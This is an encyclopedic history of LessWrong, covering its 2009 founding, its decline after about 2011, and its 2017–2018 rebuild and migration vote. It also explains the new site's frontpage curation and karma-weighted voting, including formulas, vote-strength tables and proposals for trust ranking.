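# The 2017–2018 relaunch of LessWrong and the founding of the AI Alignment Forum

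## LessWrong before 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a public site for discussing human reasoning. Much of the early writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value, appeared there. By 2016 most of the site's best-known authors had gone elsewhere. A small paid team rebuilt it in 2017, and the new version took over the old address in March 2018 after a vote by long-standing users. Later that year the same team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site that anyone can read but where only a limited group can post without review.

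### From a mailing list to a community blog

LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's work on AI. In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI works on alignment because its researchers fear that a machine far more capable than people could cause irreversible damage by pursuing a goal nobody quite intended.

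Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on Yudkowsky's mailing list, SL4, to February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". The list was for people who already knew the basics, and its subjects were superintelligent AI, threats to human survival and transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond their present limits). In a February 2002 email, Yudkowsky called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list and warned that moderation might extend to its chat room.

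The list frustrated him because, according to LessWrong's own wiki history, he thought his correspondents could not reason in ways that seemed obvious to him. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. He then went largely quiet to work on AI safety directly, but made less progress than he wanted. So he decided to teach the reasoning skills that the research needed, until there was a culture that could keep finding and training new researchers while he returned to the problem himself.

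That history is an unsigned account from years later, but Yudkowsky told much the same story. In his essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* he wrote that the institute's work had bogged down for years, until he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". The essay also explains why the site was not only about AI. Yudkowsky expected many of the people he taught to take no interest in his project, and he accepted this because campaigners for other causes would be training people who might. He thought this would work only if everyone could stop promoting their own cause while on common ground and leave arguments over which cause deserved most support to specialised venues. He seems to have applied the rule to himself, since Rice's list of events still to be written up includes an early ban on discussing the institute and "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term at the time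 for an aligned system.

The teaching began on another site, the group blog Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Its early list of contributors included Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, all of whom became known for work on AI risk. The blog belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre. It covered cognitive bias, the systematic mistakes that human minds make. nameandnature (2008), a blogger who had been working through the archives, described its purpose as part self-help and part social reform, because people who know the common patterns of error may be able to work around them or build institutions that do.

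According to *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his personal website, Yudkowsky posted on the blog of the same name every day from August 2007 to May 2009 and drew about a quarter of a million pageviews a month. AI was a recurring topic on the blog, and in November and December 2008 he and Hanson argued there at length over whether a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind.

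The lesswrong.com address was registered on 10 December 2008, in the middle of that debate. A test version went live on 26 February 2009, but only administrators could post until 5 March, when posting opened to ordinary users. Yudkowsky moved over his old posts and readers' comments as initial content, so the archive includes discussions older than the site. He recruited some of the first users from SL4. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

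### The Sequences

Readers called Yudkowsky's posts from these years the Sequences, because he arranged them in series to be read in order. They cover what counts as evidence, how words mislead, why people rarely change their minds, evolution, quantum physics and ethics. A typical one, "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", argues that a belief should lead its holder to expect particular observations, and that a belief that doesn't serves no purpose. In 2015, MIRI published an edited collection, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which gathers hundreds of the posts into twenty-six sequences.

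Readers have disagreed about how much of the Sequences was new. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the site's most popular authors, recalled in *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014) that the Sequences had astonished him even though he had a philosophy degree, but that on rereading they looked like a very well written introductory course. One commenter estimated that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work would take a reader about 70% of the way through the material on cognitive science. Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that about 60% of the ideas were standard in at least one academic field, 25% could be found well developed elsewhere after a hard search, and 15% were original. He added that a normal academic paper has about the same mix. His figures were offhand, and he had an interest in the answer, but his concession that 85% of the ideas had precedents suggests that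 the novelty lay mostly in how they were selected and combined.

He also acknowledged that he had written one post a day, with stopping as his main fear, and had not documented what he borrowed from others as well as he could have. In the preface to the book, he regretted using abstract, impressive problems as examples when readers needed help with everyday life. He regretted even more that he had taught the theory without seeing that practice was the hard part.

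The Sequences worked as a common syllabus, at least for the people who stayed. Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace and Matthew Graves, who led the later rebuilding, interviewed many old users and reported in *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017) that the vast majority of top contributors had spent at least three months just reading the Sequences and similar material, along with the comments. This reading gave regular users a large shared vocabulary, but it also meant that newcomers had a great deal to read before they could follow an argument or join one.

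### How the old site worked

The updated version of Yudkowsky's *About Less Wrong* (2009) lists three parts of the site: a main blog, a wiki and a discussion area. Trike Apps, a software company, hosted and maintained them. The software was a modified copy of Reddit's open-source code. *Lesswrong2*, an early project to replace that software, dates the copy to about 2008, while Habryka and his colleagues date it to about 2009.

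LessWrong's voting system came from Reddit. Any registered user could vote a post or comment up or down, and the votes added up to a score, called karma, for both the item and its author. On the old site, karma affected which writing readers saw and what users could do. Comments at −3 or lower were collapsed, so most readers didn't see them. Users needed 2 points to post in the discussion area and 20 to post on the main blog. They could cast at most four downvotes per point of karma, so a user with 50 points could cast 200 and a user who had never written anything could cast none.

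LessWrong's main blog, known as Main, was for polished posts, and its Discussion section was for everything else. Before Discussion was added, users posted small questions and half-formed ideas in the comments of periodic "open threads". A vote on a Main post changed its author's karma by 10 points, compared with 1 point for a vote on a Discussion post. Editors selected "promoted" posts from Main for the front page to give casual readers a filtered stream. They judged posts on new content, clarity, writing, popularity and importance. *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), by Ruben Bloom, a member of the team that rebuilt the site, found that the typical Main post ran to about 1,000 words and the typical Discussion post to about 300.

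In practice, users could not tell whether a post belonged in Main or Discussion. Chris Hallquist, who had the most karma of any author over the previous thirty days, raised this in *What is the Main/Discussion distinction, and what should it be?* The wiki listed five signs that a post suited Main, including a core topic, a lot of effort and a new, non-obvious claim, but it did not say how many a post needed. Yudkowsky had recently mentioned that he felt free to move most Main posts scoring under 5 to Discussion, a rule Hallquist had not seen published. In the replies, even experienced users disagreed about who could move posts, because the site had "moderators", "editors" and a separate set of accounts labelled "Editor". One user had decided to post everything to Discussion and let whoever was in charge promote it.

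### What people wrote about

Yudkowsky's plan explains why a site about reasoning covered AI risk, but not why the subject came to fill so much of it. That was partly because of decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. In Newcomb's problem, the subject of one of the sample posts on the About page, a very reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. One holds a thousand dollars in plain view. The other is closed, and holds a million only if the predictor foresaw that the player would take it alone. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields a thousand dollars more than taking just the closed one, yet players who take only the closed box usually get the million. The problem is mostly a curiosity for human beings, but others can copy a computer program, inspect it and run it in advance, so being predicted is an ordinary situation for it, and anyone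 designing such an agent has to decide how it should reason.

About six months after the site opened, Yudkowsky began to discuss his own answer, timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of every copy and prediction of its reasoning at once. The topic drew some of the site's heaviest debate. A user commenting on *History of LessWrong* (2018), a set of activity charts, remembered the site getting hundreds of comments a day, so many that he wrote his own software to keep up. He thought the old decision theory posts had drawn more comments than AI alignment posts did in 2018. Decision theory also had the best claim to originality of anything on the site. A reader commenting on Alexander's anniversary post disputed the view that Yudkowsky had only popularised other people's work, and called MIRI's decision theory "extremely heterodox".

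Alexander's account of the first five years is much broader. He recalled long arguments about akrasia (acting against one's better judgement), early attention to the unreliability of published medical research, and essays on how to give to charity effectively. He wrote that by 2014, 30% of users considered themselves effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good with their money or careers) and together gave over a million dollars a year.

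Outside visitors came for different topics. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* uses Google's traffic records to list the twenty most-viewed posts. "Don't Get Offended" leads with 681,000 pageviews, followed by "How to Be Happy" with 551,000 and "How to Beat Procrastination" with 378,000. No title in the list mentions AI. Among the top posts, votes had little relation to traffic. "Don't Get Offended" had a score of only 32, and a commenter attributed its traffic to its rank in Google searches for that phrase. Pageviews are therefore a weak guide to what the regular users were doing.

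### The decline

The same records show 52.2 million pageviews and 19.7 million visits between 26 February 2009 and 3 January 2017, an average of roughly 18,000 pageviews a day. The wiki's figure of "over 15,000" a day for the site's peak must therefore be well below the true number. Traffic declined from early 2012.

Other measures give different dates. The wiki places the peak of activity in 2011–13 and the trough in 2016–17. *The Decline of Discussion* (2014), a user's analysis of the Discussion section, found that the number of posts had fallen steadily since 2011, along with the karma given out each month, while the average score of a post had changed little. (The analysis left out posts with zero or negative scores, which would raise the average.) Bloom, who had access to the site's full database, found that most measures peaked around 2011 and then held steady or declined slowly until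 2015. He called what followed "The Great Decline of 2015-2017". His charts show almost no new users commenting in the months before the relaunch. Activity probably declined slowly from 2011 or 2012 and collapsed from 2015.

The site's user survey supplies numbers for most years, which *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* collects:

| Results reported | Responses |
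|---|---|
| May 2009 | 166 |
| December 2011 | 1,090 |
| December 2012 | 1,195 |
| January 2014 | 1,636 |
| January 2015 | 1,503 |
| May 2016 | 3,083 |
| Next survey | about 300 |

The record turnout of 2016 came when the site was nearly at its quietest, which suggests that thousands of people still identified with LessWrong after they stopped writing on it.

Many of them had left around 2013. Alexander published the first post on his own blog, Slate Star Codex, on 13 February of that year, and most of his writing went there from then on. Yudkowsky's attention had been divided for longer, as he published a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on LessWrong, he turned mainly to fiction around 2013, while according to LessWrong's wiki, he was free to return to AI research once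 MIRI had enough supporters; both may be true. He posted his shorter pieces on Facebook, as users in Hallquist's thread noticed with some dismay. Others moved to Twitter, Tumblr or their own blogs. Meanwhile, the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that came out of the same community, was developing its teaching at in-person workshops, and many users moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they could talk face to face.

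Those who remained also had trouble with the voting system. In July 2014 a moderator banned a user for harassing others with mass downvotes, and in December 2015 another ban followed for retaliatory downvoting. Main closed in mid-2016. In late November some long-standing users began trying to revive the site, and on 1 December the administrators switched off downvoting. By the first days of January 2017 traffic had risen slightly, but far less than it had fallen over the previous five years. Bloom later wrote that the site had come close to being frozen as a read-only archive.

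## Why the site was rebuilt and how the decision was taken

The revival attempt of late November 2016 began with an essay by Anna Salamon, who ran the Center for Applied Rationality. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016), she argued that LessWrong's writers had lost something by scattering that their separate blogs could not replace. She called this her best bet, and said that she used to think otherwise and could not fully explain why she had changed her mind.

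### Salamon's argument

Salamon argued that humanity faces dangers it will probably survive only with exceptionally good thinking, and that the people around LessWrong had a real chance of helping. As evidence she pointed to their record on AI risk, which had become a fairly respectable subject by 2016, largely through Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who were working on it around 2008. To help, she thought, these people would have to build on one another's thinking about technical AI safety, the state of the world around it, and methods of reasoning.

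She argued that cumulative thinking goes better in a single conversation, where people reply to one another, share a vocabulary, build on arguments the group already accepts, and either correct an error or answer the person who pointed it out. Such a conversation also needs a set of texts that everyone can assume the others have read. LessWrong had once provided all this. By 2016 good writing still appeared across the community, but five members in a room could no longer assume they had read the same posts. No site remained where a popular post would reliably get a response, or where readers would object if an author kept ignoring its evidence.

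Finally, she argued that an individual author gains little by posting in a common venue, because the benefit is spread over everyone who uses it. She therefore asked people to treat posting and commenting on LessWrong as a civic duty, at least for long enough to see whether the site could recover. She had considered other venues but preferred LessWrong because people there could write about almost anything and easily link to the Sequences.

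One commenter saw no strong evidence for the premise that this community was so much wiser than everyone else that its members should read each other at the expense of outsiders, and he suspected ordinary in-group bias. Someone replied that economists also mostly cite other economists, and that this had not ruined the field. The rest of Salamon's argument does not depend on the premise about wisdom, since a group of ordinary ability would also make slow progress if its members kept losing track of what they had already argued.

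Another commenter thought the problem was imaginary, because good essays already travelled from blog to blog and everyone in the thread seemed to have read the latest one. A defender of Salamon's view replied that critics also need to know that other people have read the essay, and need some confidence that a sound objection will eventually force the author to answer. A third user said that a friend had asked him how to bring a book to the community's attention, and he could offer little beyond a post on a site that few people still read and his own contacts. Someone without a friend in the community would have had a much harder time.

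### Rival explanations of the decline

Salamon explained why a common venue mattered, but not why people had left the old one. In a reply to her essay, a user called Alexandros mostly blamed the lack of a clear owner. Yudkowsky had shaped the site's culture and then left, but as far as Alexandros knew, he still owned the site and could veto changes. The banner carried three logos, and ordinary users could not tell who was responsible for what. Alexandros thought a part-time development team was barely better than none, because if there were no team, someone might at least step in.

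Alexandros also complained that the rule against politics had helped drive Alexander to his own blog, and that the site had lost Robin Hanson on its first day by requiring people to publish on LessWrong itself. He thought the code was a mess and the name had lost its appeal, partly through its association with the "basilisk", a notorious thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. He wanted a site that mainly collected links to other people's writing, run by one leader with undisputed authority, and he wanted the old LessWrong turned into an archive.

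Alexander (2017) gave a less hopeful account in *Comment on 'A history of the rationality community?'*, which he posted on Reddit on 15 August. He listed eight causes, and the first few concern Yudkowsky's unusual gifts. Yudkowsky had made decision theory, metaphysics and self-help feel like parts of one philosophy, whereas the same mixture from other authors felt like a random bulletin board. Yudkowsky could also write about subjects that attract cranks without being dull or sounding like a crank, and few of his successors could.

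The site then became an embarrassment. It drew accomplished engineers and lonely teenagers, and some of its posts began to read like parodies of the community. Moderators enforced the vague norm against politics poorly, and they could not stop a user who exploited the voting system against his opponents. Posting had become uncomfortable, so most authors avoided Main. Some of those who did post there had not noticed the norms, and their work went out to the whole readership. All this gave LessWrong a bad reputation, which kept good writers away and was reinforced by the newcomers who kept arriving.

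Alexander said the revival projects he had seen were trying to fix only this last vicious circle and part of the problem with Main. He expected them to fail because they ignored everything that had started the circle.

Others focused on who had left. A commenter on the 2017 plan for the new site missed the lazy but insightful and unusual users who argued for fun. The commenter thought they had drifted away as the wider culture lost its taste for long adversarial debates, and as ideologues arrived and tried to pull the site in their own directions. Sarah Constantin, a blogger from the site's earlier years, wrote in the 2016 thread that the best authors had taken up other work, at MIRI, at the Center for Applied Rationality or, in her own case, at a medical start-up. Another user noted that the two most promising writers after Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares, had both stopped posting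 regularly some time after MIRI recruited them. Yudkowsky had built the site to train people who would work on his problem, and its success at this may be part of why it emptied.

These accounts can all be true, but a new team could fix some of the problems more easily than others. It could settle who was in charge and replace bad software. Finding another writer like Yudkowsky would be harder, and in the 2016 user survey, respondents who said what would bring them back overwhelmingly asked for better things to read.

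### Habryka's diagnosis

Oliver Habryka, who did most of the programming for the new site, published his diagnosis and plans on 15 September 2017. He suggested asking why LessWrong should have succeeded rather than why it had failed. He argued that any online platform decays unless somebody keeps repairing it, and that no one at LessWrong had ever had the motivation, mandate and resources to do so. People had assumed that someone else would act. He largely agreed with Alexandros on this, and counted it among the problems he was most confident he had solved.

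He saw three bottlenecks beneath it. The biggest was that the community could not build on its own past work. A Facebook discussion might be excellent, but a week later its readers had forgotten it or could not find it. He compared this to doing physics with no journals, no textbook publishers and a single textbook about ten years old. The second bottleneck was that readers had no good way to see only the best writing. The third was moderation, which he wanted to make pleasant enough that moderators would keep doing it and clear enough that users would learn from it. His remedies included giving trusted users' votes more weight and creating a front page of promoted posts.

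Habryka quoted Alexander's eight points in full and tried to answer them. He agreed that he had put a lot of work into the problems with politics, trolls and Main, but said he had spent about as much time on the deeper problems. He mainly replied by comparing newcomers to undergraduates, who usually give naive answers when asked how to direct research in physics or end political corruption. Universities accept this because learning takes years, he argued, and a site that encourages newcomers to have opinions should expect even more of it. The top commenters he had interviewed typically needed three to six months before they felt comfortable commenting often, and six to eight months before they posted often. He therefore saw silly posts as a normal result of having new members, and thought the site should let people write them without making everyone read them.

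This deals fairly well with the embarrassing posts but less well with Alexander's first point, because hiding bad writing does not make good writing on ten subjects feel like one project. Habryka answered that point by saying the community already had its "tenured professors", among them Salamon, Constantin, Muehlhauser, Carl Shulman and Alexander himself. But most of them had other jobs or their own blogs, which was the original problem. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* describes the team's workaround, which was to import posts automatically from trusted authors' blogs, in full if the author agreed, so that writers could keep their own sites and still appear on LessWrong. Several of the highest-scoring posts dated September 2017 on the new site are essays that Alexander had published years earlier on Slate Star Codex.

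Some readers questioned whom the plan was for. One urged the team to interview people outside the community whose knowledge it needed, such as psychologists, national security staff and synthetic biologists, and to drop in-jokes that might put them off. Habryka answered that online communities more often fail by being boring than by being strange, and that much of LessWrong's strangeness came from deliberate experiments in how to argue. The critic replied that the weirdness was the smaller point and that the team was still designing for its existing users. Another user accused the critic of wanting to take the fun out of the site. Habryka's interviews with former users could show why they had left, but offered little evidence about people who had never wanted to join.

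In a later discussion, Habryka also qualified his main claim that nobody felt responsible. He now thought the trouble was that the people who did feel responsible were extremely busy, and hardly anyone else had the skills and was willing to give up a secure job. A public declaration can settle who is responsible, but a shortage of skilled people lasts until somebody agrees to do the work full-time.

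### From a nomination to a working site

Matthew Graves, known on the site as Vaniver, had been trying to organise improvements since 2015. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), he recalled that he had lacked some of the core skills the job needed and had never had time to make it his top priority. Salamon proposed him, in the thread under her essay, as LessWrong's "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title from open-source software for a leader with the final say. Several users agreed. Graves delayed accepting so that others could suggest alternatives. The nomination gave him no legal power, and any real transfer of authority still depended on talks with MIRI, Yudkowsky and the head of Trike Apps.

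Volunteers who wanted to help soon found the old software hard to change. One, who was fluent in the programming language, tried to add one page that would let administrators see who had voted on a comment. After four to six hours he guessed that he needed another ten to fifteen, and gave up. When someone asked whether fixing the code would cost $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000, the reply was that it would probably cost $100,000 or more.

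The appeal to civic duty did not sustain activity for long on its own either. *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1* (2017) describes a week or two of heavy activity by old users, followed by a decent run of less inspiring posts. In the replies, Graves announced that he and others had decided to abandon the old code and create an organisation with LessWrong as its main project. He gave what he called an optimistic estimate of two weeks until they were ready to move the database and perhaps another week to move it, but the new site took over the address fourteen months later.

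Part of the delay came from hopes for Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky and the programmer Alexei Andreev had started in early 2015, at first to host explanations of difficult subjects. Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018) recounts that few people besides Yudkowsky wrote for it, and that the team turned towards online discussion instead. Andreev announced the change in the thread under Salamon's essay, where Alexandros had already warned that vague promises from Arbital would only keep other people waiting. Habryka put off working on LessWrong for months because he had a vague sense that Arbital would solve the same problems, although its founders had never promised that it would.

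In early 2017 Andreev burned out and took a month off. He came back convinced that although almost everyone wanted better online debate, almost nobody would work for it. His two colleagues disagreed and left, and he continued alone until he gave up at the end of the year. He thought Arbital might have become the new LessWrong if the team had stayed on its earlier course. He also admitted he was pleasantly surprised by how active the rebuilt LessWrong was, and counted this as some evidence against his gloomy view of the community.

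Habryka joined Graves in the first half of 2017. According to Rice's timeline, the temporary address, lesserwrong.com, was registered on 30 May, and the post welcoming the first testers followed on 18 June. Habryka and Ben Pace worked full-time, and Pace helped run the project. Graves gave part-time support and oversight from MIRI, and Raymond Arnold did part-time web development. Eric Rogstad, one of the two who had left Arbital, helped design the software, and Harmanas Chopra worked on the karma system and the interviews.

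The project, which was legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality, began with $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity where Habryka had previously worked, and $10,000 from Rogstad. The charity's $80,000, about £60,000, was roughly a sixth of the £369,924 that it allocated in the first round of a new programme. One reader of the grant announcement could not imagine how anyone would spend so much on a website. Another replied that the Effective Altruism Forum had taken a couple of months to start, and that LessWrong would need about ten times as much programming. The combined $90,000 was a little below the minimum cost that the volunteers had guessed in 2016 for repairing the old code.

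Users disagreed afterwards about how much effort reviving the site had required. One thought that two or three months of programming would have been enough with the right choice of features. Another pointed out that the attempt that finally worked took about two people working full-time for a year. A third remembered at least five volunteers who had set out to make small changes to the old code and run out of energy within weeks. Given that record, the estimate of two or three months is hard to believe.

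### The beta and the vote

On 20 September 2017 the team opened the new site to anyone who wanted an account. The new site held a copy of the old database, so existing users could log in under their old names after resetting their passwords. The old site kept running at lesswrong.com in the meantime.

Graves had promised that the team would not take over the address without a vote. Once the beta ended, users who had more than 1,000 karma on 13 September 2017 would vote on the move, so that it could be stopped if the new design was a mistake. The vote opened on 11 March 2018. If more than half of the ballots opposed migration, it would be cancelled, and the old site would probably become a read-only archive. Voters could not choose to keep the old site active. Graves argued that newcomers who arrived through the Sequences found it nearly deserted and left, and that Trike Apps was struggling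 to apply security fixes to the old code and no longer wanted to maintain it.

Several voters wanted a third option, migrating later. One left both boxes blank and wrote this in the comment field because he found the new comment editor unacceptable. The editor mixed visual formatting with typed formatting marks, so it turned the underscores in a pasted web address into italics and broke the link. Others had trouble logging in or writing comments on their phones.

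Local meetup organisers had a more serious worry, that fewer people would discover their events. LessWrong was still the largest source of newcomers to the San Francisco group, and the old site had shown upcoming meetups beside every page, where people came across them by accident. The new site had only just gained a basic meetup feature, and its designers disliked sidebars because they distract readers. Arnold's team agreed that meetups should be easy to find but had not worked out how. Graves thought the site should leave beta as soon as it had all the core features of the old one, and that improvements could continue at the permanent address.

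Some critics voted for the move anyway. A few had been using GreaterWrong, an alternative interface that another user had built on the same data. One of them reasoned that an archive would leave authors unable to edit years of their posts. A harsher critic, who had not yet received a ballot, said that even a read-only archive would be better than letting the new site replace the old LessWrong.

Of 376 eligible users, 102 voted to migrate and 15 to archive. That is a turnout of 31% and a majority of 87%, and it means that 27% of the people entitled to vote actually asked for the move. (If the count left out blank ballots like the one above, turnout was slightly higher.)

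The low turnout is poor evidence of hidden opposition. Anyone who had earned 1,000 karma since 2009 could vote, and many of them had left years earlier. The team contacted them by email and private message, but voting closed after about a week, and at least one user who visited less often than that missed it by a few hours. The 259 people who didn't vote can't be counted as supporters either. Those who voted were presumably the ones who still cared about the site, and they may well have liked the project more than the rest did. The result also doesn't reflect the views of users with less karma, who couldn't vote however active they were in the beta. And since the only alternative was an archive, people could have voted to migrate because they liked the new design or just to keep LessWrong open. The vote showed that the remaining veterans would not block the change, which was the main thing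 Graves had asked them.

The transfer began at six in the evening, Pacific time, on 22 March 2018. An hour later the lesswrong.com address pointed to the new servers, while the last posts and comments were still being copied from the old site. Old links redirected to the same posts on the new site, and the team added users' old karma to the karma they had earned during the beta.

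## How the new site ranks and preserves writing

Habryka's plan to hide weak posts without forbidding them depended on how the new software sorted writing. The software also had to keep good posts in use long after they appeared.

### From an author's page to a sequence

Under Habryka's plan, a new post would first appear on its author's own page, which worked like a personal blog, and to the author's subscribers, unless they had asked only for posts above a certain score. An author with enough karma could then put the post on the frontpage, which every visitor sees by default. For other authors, a moderator could do this with the author's permission. Habryka also wanted high-karma readers to promote posts they came across, so that far more people could promote posts than had been able to promote them to Main.

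Moderators and editors would pick about three frontpage posts a week that they thought the whole community should know, and send them to subscribers. Any user could also place a post in a sequence at any time, without anyone's approval.

Moderators now decide which posts go on the frontpage. According to LessWrong's FAQ, which dates from 2019 and has since been updated, they review every new post and mark it as spam, a personal blogpost or a frontpage post. Frontpage posts should be relevant to the site's main interests, not depend on recent events, and try to explain rather than persuade. Personal blogposts can be about anything, including divisive topics and community business, but visitors to the homepage see them only if they tick a box. Authors can still refuse promotion to the frontpage.

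This was not obvious to users at first. *1/9/2018 Update* (2018) answers someone who thought anyone could post directly to the frontpage and wondered when a moderator would move a post there and whether its author might object.

More recently the team added an automatic classifier that makes a quick first decision, which moderators then check. Speed matters because posts sink as they age, so a post that reaches the frontpage late has already missed some of the time when it would have ranked highest. One author, who had appealed about half a dozen decisions and won most of the appeals, estimated that a delayed post loses around half its karma. Resetting a post's age on promotion would instead favor delayed posts, which could collect votes from readers who had ticked the box and then compete as if they were new.

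Moderators still curate about three frontpage posts a week. In January 2025 the mailing list for these posts had over 30,000 subscribers, and usually more than half of them opened the email. A few moderators can therefore show a post to about 15,000 people, regardless of its score.

### How much a vote counts

The old site gave every vote on a post or comment the same effect on its score. Habryka thought that people who regularly had good ideas would also be better at noticing them, so in the 2017 design a vote's weight depended on the voter's karma:

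weight = log₅(karma)

The base-5 logarithm of a number is the power of 5 that equals it. A user with 5 karma therefore had a vote worth 1 point, a user with 125 karma (5 × 5 × 5) had one worth 3, and a user with 1,000 had one worth about 4.3. Multiplying a user's karma by five added only one point to the value of their vote.

Suppose ten newcomers, each with 5 karma, vote a comment down, and three users, each with 1,000 karma, vote it up. The newcomers take away 10 points and the experienced users add 12.9, which leaves the comment at about +3. If all votes counted equally, it would have ended at −7, well below the −3 at which the old site collapsed a comment.

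The team dropped the exact formula in 2018, when it introduced strong votes. A user now clicks once for a normal vote and holds the button down for a strong one. The team wanted finer steps than base 5 allowed, and it picked numbers that felt right and roughly followed a base-2 curve. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a wiki page from April 2024, lists the values. The table sets some of them beside the 2017 formula:

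| Voter's karma | 2017 formula | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 6.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 7.2 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 8.2 | 2 | 16 |

In February 2020 the team lowered the maximum normal vote from 3 to 2. An experienced user's normal vote is now weaker than in the 2017 design, but the strong vote is much stronger. If everyone in the example casts a normal vote, the newcomers now win by 10 points to 6. If the three experienced users cast strong votes, they win by 18 to 10, and the newcomers cannot raise their total because their strong votes are still worth only 1.

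Users can vote strongly on everything. To limit this, the team relied on good faith and the small nuisance of holding down a button. A critic pointed out that users who respect the unwritten limit lose influence to those who ignore it. The team did not want to discipline people for using strong votes too often, because it thought votes were useful only if people could cast them without justifying them.

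Large votes are also easier to trace. When a high-karma user votes strongly on a reply in a quiet thread, the score jumps by an unusual amount, and the person who wrote the reply can guess who voted. One such user found this so awkward that the extra power felt like a disadvantage, and suggested capping votes at about 5 points.

At first the software also cast a strong upvote for every author's own comment. Most comments attract few votes, so a typical comment's score depended more on its author than on what other readers thought of it. With *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), the team made the automatic vote a normal one.

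LessWrong asks users to vote up what they want to see more of, but readers can easily vote for what they agree with instead. By July 2022 the team was testing a separate agree/disagree vote on comments. A reader can now upvote a comment and also mark that they disagree with it. The FAQ describes the agree/disagree vote only for comments, while frontpage ranking depends on the karma of posts.

### Trust computed from votes

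Habryka saw the 2017 formula as a stopgap. He was experimenting with a system based on PageRank, Google's method that ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had applied the same idea to people and called it "eigendemocracy". In Habryka's version, a user would gain trust from the upvotes of trusted users.

The definition is circular, but linear algebra can solve it. In the simplest version, each user passes on trust in proportion to their upvotes. If *tᵢ* is the trust of user *i*, and *aᵢⱼ* is the share of user *j*'s upvotes that go to user *i*, then

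*tᵢ* = Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ tⱼ*

Suppose Ann gives all her upvotes to Ben, Ben divides his equally between Ann and Cal, and Cal gives all of his to Ann. The only division of trust that satisfies all three equations is 40% for Ann, 40% for Ben and 20% for Cal. Ben gets as much trust as Ann even though he has only one supporter, because that supporter, Ann, has a lot of trust to pass on.

One commenter objected that a person could exploit the system by opening a hundred fake accounts that upvote one another. A calculation that treats all accounts alike would count them as a hundred people. The commenter proposed naming a few trusted accounts in the site's settings and having trust spread only from them, through upvotes. The fake accounts would then gain no trust unless a trusted account upvoted one of them. The commenter told anyone who found this unfair that the team should not pursue fairness at all,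 because a system that was fair to every account would also be fair to the fake ones.

The commenter also doubted that a vote on a comment should count as a vote on a person. Some people write good comments but would make bad moderators, and the commenter would have given weight to Carl Shulman's votes even if he had never commented.

In 2018, the team still hoped to move towards such a system, and gave this as one reason for not letting users choose any vote strength up to their maximum. But the 2024 scale still depends only on a user's total karma.

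*Dynamic karma and static karma* instead proposes separate numbers for showing whose writing deserves attention and for setting how much a person's vote counts. Moderators would hand out voting power, which users could pass on to others and would use up by voting. A reader worried that a group whose posts were excellent, but not to the moderators' taste, would struggle to gain karma. The proposer replied that a group whose posts the moderators dislike is close to the definition of a spammer, and asked by what other standard the posts would be excellent.

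A more sympathetic commenter warned that almost any new feature makes the site harder to understand, and that people hate using up a limited supply of anything. The commenter had finished four *Final Fantasy* games and used only two health potions, saving the rest in case a later fight was harder. Complexity probably counted against the PageRank idea as well, because few users could predict how their vote would affect a whole network of trust, whereas anyone can look up the value of a vote in a table.

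### Does weighting reward agreement?

*Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (Latin for "must be destroyed") argues against weighting votes at all. It concedes that well-known users earned their standing with good ideas, and that individual readers can remind themselves that these users are sometimes wrong. But everybody sees the same scores and knows that others see them, so the scores create a shared impression that well-known users are always right. The post calls this a catastrophe even if those users are nearly always right. Its milder remedies include sorting by the unweighted count while still displaying the weighted one, and no longer counting comments towards voting weight.

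A commenter on *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* replied that this leaves out a possible benefit of weighting. Weighting does harm if it drowns out valuable outsiders or if high-karma users have worse judgement than others. But if high-karma users have better judgement, which the commenter thought likely, weighting makes scores more accurate, and that gain could outweigh the harm. The post gave no evidence that either harm was happening.

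The same argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, which adopted LessWrong's voting system. *Revisiting the karma system* points out that the users with the most karma tend to be the most active, and probably the most committed to the movement. Even with equal votes, these users would give extra attention to posts that fit the group's existing beliefs, and their heavier votes multiply the effect. A defender of weighting replied that when five newcomers vote down something valuable, one respected user can rescue it.

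Karma is also a rough measure of judgement because it is a running total. Two hundred comments that score 5 points each add as much karma as five posts that score 200. Established users also raise one another's totals faster because their votes are larger. Karma transferred from the old site added another distortion, because a vote on a Main post had counted tenfold toward its author's karma. One Main post with a score of 50 gave its author 500 karma, enough for a vote of 3.9 points under the 2017 formula.

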